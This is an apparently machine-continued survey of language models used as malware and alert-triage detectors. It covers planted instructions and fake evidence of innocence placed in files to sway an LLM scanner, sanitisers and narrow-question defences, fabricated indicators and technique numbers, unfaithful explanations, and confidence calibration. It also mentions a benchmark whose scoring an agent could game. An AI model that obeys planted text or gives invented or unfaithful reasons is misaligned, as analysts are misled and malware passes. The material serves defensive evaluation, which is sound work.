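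One file isn't enough to rank the models, and providers change their filters often. But some of the blocked models had started to describe the malicious code before the filter deleted their answer, so a refusal doesn't mean that the model was fooled. The danger is that the surrounding software may treat a missing answer as "nothing found" and let the package pass. Cohen recommends sending every refusal to another tool or a person.

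### One average, very different models

Choi tested planted instructions on the malicious half of the 182-file set, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. The prompt already marked text from the program as untrusted and told the models not to follow instructions in it. Recall changed by +3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +6.6) when the models wrote the label themselves, and by −1.5 points (−7.7 to +4.5) when a formula scored their claims. Neither change is clearly different from zero.

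The average for scored claims hides a large difference between models:

| Model, with scored claims | Malicious files that raised an alert before | Alerts lost after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 28 |
| Gemma4-31B | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64 | 0 |

Recall barely fell overall because other malicious files began to raise alerts. With about 90 malicious files and three models, a drop of 1.5 points is a net loss of about four alerts. The models lost 33 alerts, so they must have gained about 29. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of 28 of 44 alerts.

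The alert thresholds may explain part of the difference. Gemini's claims had to add up to 6.1 points to raise an alert, compared with 2.1 for Gemma and about 3.0 for GLM. A malicious file therefore needed more claims, or more severe ones, under Gemini, and losing a few could bring the total below the threshold. Choi didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a team that used Gemini with this formula would have lost most of its alerts on these files, which the pooled result doesn't show.

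Choi also tried adding benign-looking material instead of instructions. With labels the models wrote themselves, recall fell by 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.1). The loss is small, but it fits Canale's finding that apparent evidence of innocence does more harm than a command. Choi used fixed changes to stored evidence, so an attacker who kept adjusting the text might do better.

### Why narrow questions weren't enough

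A developer can make planted text less relevant by asking the model about specific behaviors. A general assurance that a program is safe bears directly on "Is this malware?" but not on "Does this program inject code into another process?" Basciano and colleagues added 14 planted texts, including instructions and false claims, to descriptions of programs. The texts moved 70.50% of CLM-8B's verdicts on malware towards benign, but only 11.05% of its answers to the 32 narrow questions.

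The detector built on those narrow answers still failed, with its detection rate falling from 59.50% to 1.50% at the threshold the team had set in advance.

If 11.05% of the answers shift, that affects three or four of the 32 answers for an average program. Suppose a simpler detector adds up 32 scores and raises an alert at 10 points. A malicious file scores 11, but planted text lowers four of the scores by 0.3 each. The total drops to 9.8 and the alert disappears, even if no answer changes from yes to no. The real detector combines the answers with decision trees, but shifts towards benign build up in a similar way. The trees were trained only on files without planted text, so they could not correct for these shifts.

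A new threshold can correct for a reworded question, but not for planted text, which changes the scores of only the files that contain it. A threshold low enough to catch those files would also flag many harmless files whose scores hadn't changed.

The two detectors that used a classifier trained on CLM-8B's internal representation held up better:

| Detector | Malware caught without planted text | Malware caught with planted text |
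|---|---|---|
| One question about malware | 6.50% | 0.00% |
| 32 narrow questions | 59.50% | 1.50% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal representation | 88.00% | 72.00% |
| Narrow questions and classifier combined | 89.50% | 52.00% |

The classifier's advantage came with more false alarms: it flagged 23.26% of benign files that contained planted text, compared with 9.30% for the combined detector. Few harmless programs contain such text, so these false alarms may matter less than the missed malware.

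Even filler with no message can cause a detector based on narrow questions to miss malware. Adding harmless-looking material amounting to 25% of a program's description changed only 4.05% of the narrow answers and none of the single-question verdicts, but it cut the narrow-question detector's detection rate from 78.38% to 41.44% on the malware in that test. A developer who checks only the individual answers would miss this drop, so the test needs to include the trees and the threshold.

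### Marking and cleaning the text

The easiest defence is to put the evidence between clear markers and tell the model that everything inside is untrusted. David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking the data made planted commands less likely to succeed. Choi and Canale both used this defence in every test, so their results don't show how much it helped. Canale's adaptive attacker succeeded despite it. Telling the model to treat the evidence as data doesn't stop it from believing a false explanation in that evidence.

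Software can also clean the text before the model reads it. Basciano and colleagues built a cleaner that standardises unusual characters and removes control characters and chat markers. When it finds text that seems to address an analyst, it leaves that text in place and adds a warning line.

A check that warns of planted text recognised all 14 planted texts and raised no warning on 10 harmless strings. But on a larger set of development files, it flagged 16.67% of benign programs and only 2.00% of malware, so the trained detectors learned to treat the warning as a sign of safety. Adding the warning to the model's input cut the classifier's detection rate on planted text from 72.00% to 33.00%, and the combined detector's from 52.00% to 28.00%. The team suggests showing the warning to an analyst and keeping it out of the text the model reads.

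Cohen goes further and recommends treating planted text as evidence against the file. That makes sense when someone has plainly written the text to manipulate a scanner. An automatic warning is weaker evidence. In the development files, such warnings were about eight times as common among benign programs as among malware, although that malware predates the use of language models as scanners. Searching for known phrases won't catch everything, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways, as David C points out.

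### Checking claims outside the model

Ordinary software can verify some claims without relying on the model's judgment. It can check a file's digital signature to see who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If a program's text names a well-known publisher but the file has no valid signature from that publisher, the detector has no reason to give the name any weight. A SOC can check alerts the same way. If an alert field contains a claim that someone approved the activity, software can look for the approval in records that the attacker can't edit.

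These checks establish where a file came from but don't show what it does. Many harmless programs have no signature, including open-source tools in Choi's benign set. Attackers can also take over a trusted source. According to the security company Zscaler, attackers compromised a Red Hat engineer's account in June 2026 and abused trusted publishing, which lets a repository accept releases from an approved build system. A malicious package released that way could pass a provenance check.

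If the detector simply adds the result of a signature check to the prompt, as "valid signature", an attacker may be able to plant text in the file that looks the same. A safer design has fixed code apply the result after the model has answered, or puts it in a field that text from the file can't reach or imitate.

### Keeping a detector that doesn't read prose

A detector based on fixed rules or measured properties can't follow instructions planted in a file, but it also has to be good at finding malware. Choi's fixed rules gave the same verdicts with and without the planted instructions. In the main test they caught only 50.7% of the Windows malware and none of the 298 malicious Linux files, while flagging 24.2% of the benign Windows programs.

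Basciano and colleagues got much better results from a simple classifier that used structured facts such as a program's imports and capabilities. It caught 88.24% of the malware and flagged 1.91% of benign files. On the older SOREL-20M malware it caught 66.46%, compared with 54.75% for their best detector built on CLM-8B. Researchers at the security company Socket, quoted by SC Media, found that file-matching rules and behavioral checks still worked against the June 2026 packages, and that the planted text mainly threatened systems that put a language model first.

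Attackers can also evade conventional detectors. In Canale's tests of a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, an attacker who knew the network's internals evaded detection with up to 16.8% of malware samples. The network also flagged 29.9% of benign programs built with tools absent from its training data.

The second detector protects against planted text only if the language model can't overrule it. The classifier based on structured facts flagged 1.91% of benign files, and the narrow-question detector flagged 1.19%. If either one can raise an alert, the pair will catch at least 88.24% of the malware in that test whatever planted text does to the language model, as long as the text leaves the structured facts unchanged. The pair would flag at most 3.10% of benign files. If the SOC instead lets the language model dismiss the classifier's alerts, planted text could again hide nearly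 all of that malware.

Evidence from another source can also keep an attack from being missed. Canale used planted text to try to get alerts from seven attacks closed in a complete triage system, which used Gemini 4 and limited which alerts the model could close. Gemini closed the targeted alert in two of the seven, but both attacks had also raised other alerts that the planted text couldn't reach.

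## Are the indicators, technique labels and reasons in the explanation true?

Most explanations mix true and false statements. Ryan and colleagues asked 13 models which signs of attack appeared in 370 malicious Python packages. Of the usable answers, 92.5% included at least one sign that was there, and 82.8% included at least one that wasn't. Every package was malware, so a verdict of "malicious" would have been right each time, which makes a correct verdict weak evidence that the reasons given with it are true.

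### One explanation, checked claim by claim

Suppose a detector receives an evidence bundle for a Windows program that nobody has run. The bundle lists four imports (`OpenProcess`, `WriteProcessMemory`, `CreateRemoteThread` and `InternetReadFile`) and two strings, the address `203.0.113.25` and the file name `update.dat`. The detector correctly labels the program malicious and gives five reasons, some with technique numbers from MITRE ATT&CK.

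| Claim in the explanation | Result of checking it |
|---|---|
| The program imports `WriteProcessMemory` and `CreateRemoteThread` | True. Both names are in the bundle |
| It contains the address `203.0.113.52` | False. The bundle has `203.0.113.25`, so this is a fabricated indicator |
| It injects code into another process (T1055) | T1055 is process injection, so the number fits, but the imports show only that the program could do this |
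| It downloads a second program (T1048) | T1048 exists but covers sending stolen data out. T1105, which covers bringing files in, would fit better. The download is also only a capability |
| It hides the injected code (T1055.099) | ATT&CK has no such number, and nothing in the bundle shows hiding |

A short script can search the bundle for every name and address quoted in the explanation and look up every technique number. Without this check, a SOC might block the false address, `203.0.113.52`, which would leave the real server reachable and could cut off a harmless one.

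Software can also catch some claims that present a capability as observed behavior. If the bundle records that nobody ran the program, "injects code" can't be an observation. Choi wrote this distinction into the malware detector's prompt, along with the rule that networking functions can support a claim that a program can communicate, but not a claim that it did. Choi also wrote that a missing record can't support a claim that the program did nothing.

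These checks can reject a true claim. If the program stores an encoded server address and the model decodes it correctly, a search of the bundle won't find the decoded address. The script has to decode the string too, or mark the claim as an inference for a person to check.

These checks can also pass a misleading explanation. Debuggers import `WriteProcessMemory` and `CreateRemoteThread` for legitimate reasons, so the true claim in the table is weaker evidence than it sounds. An explanation might leave out a valid signature from a company that makes debuggers, and checking what the model wrote won't reveal the omission. Finding an address in the bundle also doesn't show what the program uses it for. It could be in a help message, or an attacker could have planted it.

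### Predicted and actual signs in Python packages

Ryan and colleagues compared each answer with an earlier study's labels for individual lines of code. They sorted the results by whether the model found the true signs and whether it added false ones.

| Outcome | True signs found | False signs added | Share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hit | All | No | 0.3% |
| Over-detection | All | Yes | 2.1% |
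| Under-detection | Some | No | 16.2% |
| Mixed | Some | Yes | 73.9% |
| Mismatch | None | Yes | 6.8% |
| Silent miss | None | No | 0.7% |

Two more outcomes apply only to benign packages, which this task didn't include. The study counts everything except a correct hit as imperfect, which gives an error rate of 99.7%.

That standard is very strict, because a package often had eight or nine true signs and the model chose from a list of 47. Suppose a model finds each of eight true signs with probability 0.9 and leaves out each of the other 39 with probability 0.98. If these judgments are independent, it gets the whole list right about 20% of the time (0.9⁸ × 0.98³⁹). Ryan and colleagues recommend scores that give credit for partly correct answers.

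The models still did poorly by those measures. Averaged over the signs, with common signs counting for more, precision was 0.70 and recall was 0.41. The models were better at naming the general kind of behavior, with an F1 of 0.69 for seven broad categories compared with 0.48 for the individual signs. For example, one package was labeled "combosquatting" (adding words to a well-known package's name), but the model answered "typosquatting" (misspelling one). An analyst would still learn that the name was meant to deceive.

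Models report some indicators much more reliably than others. They were right 93% of the time when they reported encryption used to hide code, 31% when they reported a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a remote command line, and 16% when they reported a payload dropper. These figures come only from malware. A detector that also examines benign packages would have more chances to report false indicators, so its precision would probably be lower.

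Many of the missed signs depend on facts outside the code. Models missed 97.2% of combosquatting and 60.3% of suspicious author identities. Detecting combosquatting requires information about which packages are popular, and detecting a suspicious author may require the author's history. A registry lookup could supply both. Models also missed 81.3% of the cases in which code suppressed its own error messages. The suppression is visible in the code, but careless developers also write code that does this.

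Searching the file won't reveal that an indicator is false if the model misread real code. When a model calls an ordinary download a payload dropper, the search would find the download command and appear to confirm the claim. A person, or a tool that traces where the downloaded data goes, has to check whether the program installs malware.

Some answers counted as false were better than the labels. In a package called `secretinspector`, the labels included a reverse shell that could never run because the package's author had commented it out. Qwen-3-4B instead reported a shell command that would run. This answer counted as a mismatch because it shared no indicator with the labels, but Ryan and colleagues judged it more accurate. They don't say how many such cases they found, so the true error rate is somewhat uncertain.

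Longer packages produced worse explanations. Mean F1 was 0.47 to 0.49 for packages of up to 34 lines and 0.38 for longer ones. The median package in this test had only 36 lines. Ryan and colleagues conclude that language models should flag packages for human review but shouldn't be trusted to explain what the malware does.

### Asking about items that aren't there

A more direct test for fabricated indicators is to ask a model about something that isn't in the evidence. Basciano and colleagues adapted this method from POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are missing from a picture. They asked ten models whether particular imports, strings and capabilities were in a program's description, and counted every "yes" about an absent item as a fabrication.

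| How the team chose the absent items | Fabrication rate, ten models | Fabrication rate, CLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.00% to 16.52% | 10.63% |
| Among the most frequent items | 0.12% to 19.07% | 1.29% |
| Among items that often occur with those present | 0.00% to 19.81% | 1.10% |

CLM-8B's errors were concentrated in random import names, 17.15% of which it wrongly labeled as present. A model that guesses from general knowledge should instead do worst on frequent and related items, because those seem most likely to be present. CLM-8B never affirmed an absent capability. This difference between imports and capabilities matters for the detector built on its 32 narrow questions, which are about behaviors more than the names of individual functions.

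A low fabrication rate is only useful if the model also recognises the items that are present, because a model that always answered "no" would have a rate of zero. CLM-8B confirmed 94.54% of them.

Even a modest false-confirmation rate can make most confirmations false when few of the items are present. Suppose an analyst asks CLM-8B about 20 import names, two that are in the program and 18 random ones that are not. At the measured rates, it would confirm about 1.9 of the two real imports and 3.1 of the absent ones. A plain text search would get all 20 right, so it makes little sense to use a model for this check.

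### Technique numbers that don't exist or don't fit

A technique number can be wrong because it isn't in ATT&CK or because it belongs to a different technique. Checking that the number exists catches only the first error.

The lookup has to use a known version of the catalogue, because MITRE adds, withdraws and replaces entries between versions. Version 19.1 of the main catalogue has 697 active techniques and sub-techniques, according to *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026). A model trained on an older version may give a technique number that is no longer valid. MITRE publishes records of which entries replaced which, so software can tell an outdated number from an invented one.

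Valid technique numbers that don't match the activity are harder to detect than invalid ones. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, tested how well models identify a technique from records of activity on a Linux machine. They used 347 attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of tests labeled by technique. Their software recorded each attack, reduced the record to a graph of processes and commands, and masked any technique numbers in the commands so that a model couldn't copy the answer.

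Each model then returned five candidate techniques in order of confidence. The best of the seven models that the team ran on its own hardware included the right technique among its five in 66.57% of cases. The team put the gap between these local models and Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger cloud model, at 24 to 28 percentage points, so results from small local models may not apply to the strongest ones.

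Adding relevant ATT&CK passages to the prompt improved every local model, by up to 15.44 points. Lupinacci and colleagues also found models giving the right technique name with the wrong number, or the reverse. A detector should therefore return both, so that software can check them against the catalogue and find mismatches. If the detector returns only a number, the software can't detect one that is valid but unintended.

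More than half of the attacks, 181 of 347, failed to finish, some because a program was missing or the user lacked permission. Accuracy on techniques did not drop much on these failed attacks. A command that Linux blocks from reading the file of password hashes still contains that file's name, so a model can correctly label the attempt as credential dumping. An analyst could wrongly take the label to mean that someone stole the hashes, so the explanation needs to indicate whether the action succeeded.

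A hit rate counts an invented technique number and a valid but wrong one as the same error, so it doesn't show how often either occurs. Some tests also give the model help that a detector may not have. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) prints the prompt for CTIBench-ATE, which tests how well a model finds techniques in threat reports. The prompt includes the full list of technique numbers, and a model that can copy from a list is less likely to invent a number. The prompt also asks for main techniques only, so the test can't measure errors in choosing sub-techniques.

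Scoring can also hide wrong technique numbers. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-examines a benchmark in which an agent writes a detection rule for an attack campaign. The benchmark's own scoring gives credit for correct technique numbers anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and deducts nothing for wrong ones, so an agent that printed the whole catalogue would get full marks. The study instead scores only the techniques that the agent attaches to its final rule. Three language models judge whether these techniques match the answer key, and can accept a match even if the number differs.

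Some disagreement over labels is unavoidable. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), GPT-5.1 proposed technique labels for malicious code and two people reviewed them. The reviewers disagreed mostly about which sub-technique applied, or about code that has both harmless and hostile uses. Such a mistake may not matter to an analyst, but a technique from the wrong part of the catalogue can waste money. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) links techniques to recommended security measures and counts the unnecessary measures that wrong predictions lead to.

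### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

An explanation that contains only true statements may still not describe how the model reached its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Choi cites two 2023 experiments on this problem. Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied between tasks and models.

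The models in those experiments are long out of date, but a SOC can run similar tests on a current detector. It could change one field that the explanations never mention, such as the program's compile date. If the verdict then changes from "malicious" to "benign" in nine of ten runs while every explanation still discusses only imports, the date influenced the verdict and the explanations left it out. The SOC also needs ten runs on the unchanged file, because some verdicts vary between runs anyway.

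The opposite test removes something that the explanation does cite, such as a suspicious import. If the verdict stays the same, the import wasn't necessary for it. The explanation may still be faithful, because the remaining evidence may have been enough by itself. The same tests apply to models that write long reasoning before they answer, since the answer may not depend on every step.

An explanation requested later may also differ from the one given with the original verdict. Choi's main test kept the labels and confidence scores but not the short justifications. For a later analysis, Choi sent the same prompt and evidence to three of the models again and collected the justifications from those replies. Choi notes that these are separate responses, not the reasons that came with the original verdicts. Similarly, if an analyst asks a detector on Tuesday why it closed an alert on Monday,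 the detector generates a new response, which may even contain a different verdict.

The detector that Basciano and colleagues built on CLM-8B has a similar limitation, although it writes no prose. It shows an analyst the model's answers to the 32 questions about behavior, which are inputs to its verdict. But it also uses the classifier trained on CLM-8B's internal representation, which gives a score without a list of behaviors. The combined detector caught 93.47% of the test malware and the answers alone caught 57.90%, so at least 35% of the malware raised an alert only with the combined detector. An analyst who reads the 32 answers for one of those files may not find what caused the alert.

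### Making the claims part of the calculation

Choi's scored-claims design makes the link between reasons and verdict explicit, because anyone with the stored claims can see how many points each one added.

Suppose GLM-5.2 had made two claims about the invented program, both at severity 3. The claim about suspicious imports adds 2.2 points and the claim about a network address adds 1.0. The total of 3.2 is above GLM's alert threshold of 3.025, so the system raises an alert. If a reviewer deletes the address claim because it is false, the total drops to 2.2 and the alert disappears. The program is still malware, and the bundle does contain a suspicious address, so the reviewer should have corrected the claim instead of deleting it. When the model writes the label itself, a SOC can't see how removing a claim would affect the verdict.

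This transparency lowered accuracy for all six models, by amounts ranging from 3.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 20.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table covers files where both methods gave usable answers.

| Model | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, scored claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% |
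| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% |

Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of the gap. Choi also tried the thresholds that worked best on the test files themselves, which gave scored claims an unfair advantage, but the balanced accuracy of direct verdicts was still 2.2 to 16.1 points higher. Scored claims also depended more on obvious warning signs. Deleting the indicator fields lowered recall by 29.2 points for scored claims and 10.0 points for direct verdicts.

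The result may be specific to this formula and these models. Gemma3-27B, which the provider withdrew during the study, was 16.3 points more accurate with scored claims because its direct verdicts flagged many benign files. The choice of formula also has a large effect, as Choi found that the test formula and the one in the deployed version of the system assigned the same label to only 49.5% of the stored records.

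Scored claims can still be false. Choi didn't have experts check them, so the study doesn't show whether a claim that raised a file's score was true. In an optional second call, a model marks each claim as supported, plausible or unsupported, but the tested formula didn't use those marks. The second call uses the same model family and evidence as the first, so it may repeat the first call's mistakes. Liu and Gao had some success with separate checks on false notes about source code, which suggests that such checks are worth testing properly on malware claims.

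A SOC could keep the more accurate direct verdict, ask for a list of claims alongside it, and match those claims to the evidence, but it could no longer be sure that the claims produced the verdict. The structured format doesn't seem to carry much more information than ordinary prose. Choi trained simple classifiers to identify a file's malware family from each kind of output, and those using claims scored between 0.7 points lower and 4.6 points higher than those using short written justifications.

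### When nobody can check a published analysis

Explanations also reach people who never saw the evidence. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) describes how someone sent the German security company a file that its products hadn't detected, with a link to an online article that supposedly analysed it. G DATA's analysts found the file clean.

The article gave no file hash, so the analysts couldn't tell whether it was wrong about the file they had or might have been right about a different one. It also listed the identifiers of several browser extensions, but those identifiers now led to different files from the ones it described.

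The analysts thought the article read as if a language model had written it. G DATA doesn't treat that as evidence, and says it can't prove the report false or show who wrote it. The case still shows that an unsupported analysis can take up other people's time months after publication. G DATA also warns that news sites may make such a report look more credible by repeating it.

G DATA asks researchers to publish the hash of every file they examine, unless legal or confidentiality reasons prevent it. A hash would let another analyst find the same file and check the strings, addresses and behaviors the article reports.

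## Does the model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A model's stated confidence usually doesn't match how often it is right. In published tests on phishing emails and prompt injection (text written to take over a language model), language models and decision models reported probabilities that were off by 16 to 54 percentage points on average. A team with labelled examples can often shrink that gap, but the corrected probabilities are no better at separating malicious artifacts from benign ones.

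A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of its verdicts at 0.90 confidence are right, about 70% of those at 0.70, and so on. Calibration is a property of many verdicts together, so a single verdict doesn't show whether a detector is well calibrated, even if it is wrong at 0.99 confidence.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a detector returns 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
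|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots confidence along the bottom and the share of correct verdicts up the side. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Both points here fall below it, so the detector is overconfident at both confidence levels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

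$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right| = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of verdicts, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group's verdicts that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's mean confidence. Real detectors return many different confidence values, so evaluators group verdicts into confidence bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width.

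The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{48(0.05)^2 + 12(0.95)^2 + 26(0.30)^2 + 14(0.70)^2}{100} \approx 0.20$$

Lower is better for both measures, but only the Brier score also rewards confidence that helps separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. If the detector had reported its overall accuracy, 0.74, as its confidence in all 100 verdicts, its ECE would be zero, but the number wouldn't help a reviewer choose which verdicts to check. Reporting 0.80 and 0.65 would also give an ECE of zero, and it would show the reviewer where more of the errors are. The Brier score is slightly better in this second case (0.187 compared with 0.192).

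Two further measures come from *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026), which studies the security of code that models write, not detection. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so unlike ECE it shows whether confidence is too high or too low. In the example it is 0.85 − 0.74 = 0.11. The false trust rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and have a confidence of at least 0.8, which is 12% in the example. These errors are probably the most dangerous ones for a SOC that acts automatically on confident verdicts.

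Studies also differ in what they call confidence. Some test the detector's confidence in its verdict, and others test the probability it gives that the artifact is malicious. For a benign verdict at 0.90 confidence, that probability is 0.10. If a detector gives 100 files a 0.90 probability of being malicious, all 100 might be malicious, while 20 of another 100 files given a probability of 0.10 might be. In that case, 180 of its 200 verdicts are right, which matches its confidence of 0.90 in each verdict, so ECE based on confidence is zero. ECE based on the probability of malware is 0.10, because the detector is underconfident in its malicious verdicts and overconfident in its benign ones.

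### Four sources of a confidence score

| Signal | How the detector gets it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The model writes a figure with its verdict | The figure is generated text, with no necessary link to past accuracy |
| Label probability | Software reads the probability of the label token | It can be near 1 for right and wrong verdicts alike, and some services don't reveal it |
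| Agreement between samples | The detector asks several times and counts matching verdicts | An error that recurs every time looks like certainty |
| Trained judge | A second model, trained on verdicts known to be right or wrong, assesses each new one | It needs many labelled cases and may do worse on new data |

Confidence scores that the model states in its reply are the easiest to get, because any model that can write can give one. Siddiq and colleagues caution that these scores may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty. Software can also record a score that the model never gave. When Malik and colleagues tested models on phishing emails, their code recorded a confidence of 0.5 whenever it couldn't find a number in the reply.

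Missing attacks with high confidence is the more serious failure. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.5 to give the probability that a text was a prompt-injection attack, along with a decision and a short reason. The model missed 7,163 attacks and gave them a mean probability of 0.059, which is an average confidence of about 94% that they were not attacks.

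Instead of asking a model to write a confidence score, a detector can use the probability the model assigns to its label. This can work reasonably well if the model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning first. Khanna and colleagues trained a version of their alert classifier to return only a label and used the token probability as its confidence. In its most confident group of benign verdicts, 98.9% were right on validation data and 98.3% on later test data. But that group contained only 21.8% of the benign test alerts, compared with 64.8% for the full system, which used written reasoning and a trained judge.

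Token probabilities can also be badly overconfident. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which studied decisions made by AI agents rather than security verdicts, found that a Gemma model's token probabilities averaged 0.98, while only 79% of its decisions were right.

Measuring agreement takes more computation, since every extra sample is another call. The scores are also coarse. With five calls and two possible labels, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Agreement also can't expose errors that the model makes every time. Khanna and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 2,048 validation alerts during self-training, the stage in which their classifier learned from its own written analyses. By the end of that stage, all eight answers were wrong on 5.4% of the alerts, so an agreement score would have assigned the highest possible confidence to each of these wrong verdicts.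 Overall accuracy was 81.7%, so these alerts accounted for about 30% of all errors.

Later training made the classifier more accurate and more consistent. Among alerts sampled at least eight times, the share answered correctly every time rose, the share with mixed answers fell, and a small group was still wrong every time. A SOC that relied on disagreement between samples to find errors would then have found fewer that way, although the classifier would also have made fewer.

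### Why reasoning makes the label look certain

CrowdStrike's classifier writes its conclusion before it returns a label, so by then the label's probability is close to 1 whether the analysis was sound or not. The uncertainty hasn't gone away, but it is in the choice of reasoning, before the label. For an alert $x$, the model's overall probability of answering "malicious" is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{malicious} \mid x, r)$$

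where $r$ stands for each analysis that the model could write. Suppose that 60% of its possible analyses conclude that the alert is malicious and 40% that it is benign, and that the label matches the conclusion 99% of the time. The overall probability of "malicious" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A detector that reads the label token after a single analysis will see 0.99, for one label or the other.

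The agreement method samples many analyses, which would recover the 0.60. But that figure measures only how often the model reaches that answer, not how often the answer is right.

Khanna and colleagues trained a second model, the calibrator, to judge whether each verdict is correct. For its training data, they generated four answers to each of their 388,336 training alerts and marked each answer correct or incorrect against the human label. The calibrator responds with a single token, "correct" or "incorrect". The team turned off its written reasoning to keep that reasoning from distorting the token's probability, the same problem the calibrator was built to solve in the first model.

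### The judge that answered 0.73

As an untrained judge, the base model gave almost every verdict a confidence near 0.73. That value arises when the log-probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" differ by 1:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.731$$

The gap between the untrained judge's scores for the two answer words was nearly the same size each time, so its size gave almost no information about the alert. No threshold could therefore identify verdicts safe enough to close alerts automatically, whether or not the team had trained the classifier.

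A score like that can still look well calibrated. With the prompt the team chose, the base classifier was right on 72.0% of validation alerts. If a judge had given every verdict a 0.73 chance of being correct, its ECE would have been about 0.01. That is an excellent ECE, but the score would not have helped anyone decide which alerts to close, because it would have been the same for all of them.

Training the calibrator mattered more than training the classifier. With a trained calibrator, the base classifier had 39.2% of benign test alerts in its high-confidence group, and training the classifier too raised this to 64.8%. The calibrator transferred less well for benign verdicts than for malicious ones. The drop to 90.8% on the test alerts affected only high-confidence benign verdicts, while the share of high-confidence malicious verdicts that were right barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.9%.

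### Calibration on malware, phishing and prompt injection

Evidence is missing on whether models' stated confidence in malware verdicts matches their accuracy. Choi's malware detector recorded a confidence with every verdict, but Basciano and colleagues point out that the study never compared those numbers with the model's accuracy.

Basciano and colleagues tested the probabilities from their own detectors on Windows programs. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) before and after they corrected the probabilities using separate labelled files. It also gives AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank malicious files above benign ones. The calibration figures assume that half of all files are malicious.

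| Source of the probability | ECE before | ECE after | Brier after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, one question | 0.369 | 0.048 | 0.206 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-8B, Yes/No tokens | 0.303 | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.739 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, Yes/No tokens | 0.154 | 0.032 | 0.154 | 0.859 |
| decider-2b, one question | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.214 | 0.668 |
| Kev-0.8B, one question | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.219 | 0.693 |
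| Classifier on structured facts, no language model | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.990 |
| Classifier on CLM-8B's internal representation | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.994 |

After correction, Qwen3-8B's ECE was almost as low as that of the classifier on structured facts, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.183 compared with 0.031. Giving every file a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so Qwen3-8B did only modestly better than it would have without looking at the files. The detectors that asked a single question were badly calibrated at first. Correction made them fairly well calibrated, but they remained poor at telling malware from harmless programs.

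The phishing test by Malik and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a decision model and stated confidence.

| Model | Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model's output | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Stated number | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Stated number | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Stated number | 0.218 | 0.232 |

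Jev did best, but its lead over Nemotron on ECE is far too small to mean much after one run on 1,500 emails. The emails were split almost evenly between phishing and legitimate, so always answering 0.5 would again give a Brier score of about 0.25. Llama 4 Maverick classified 72.8% of the emails correctly, yet its probabilities scored only slightly better than that. The models never saw the message text, so they might be better or worse calibrated on whole emails.

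The worst result for a decision model comes from detecting prompt injection. Lan and colleagues at eBay scored 47,611 texts, 88.2% of them attacks, with Jev, GPT-5.5 and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built for this task. "Scaled" rows show results after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Attacks missed | Mean attack probability on missed attacks |
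|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 64.9% | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.5, stated | 0.897 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 17.1% | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5, scaled | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.165 | 17.1% | 0.131 |
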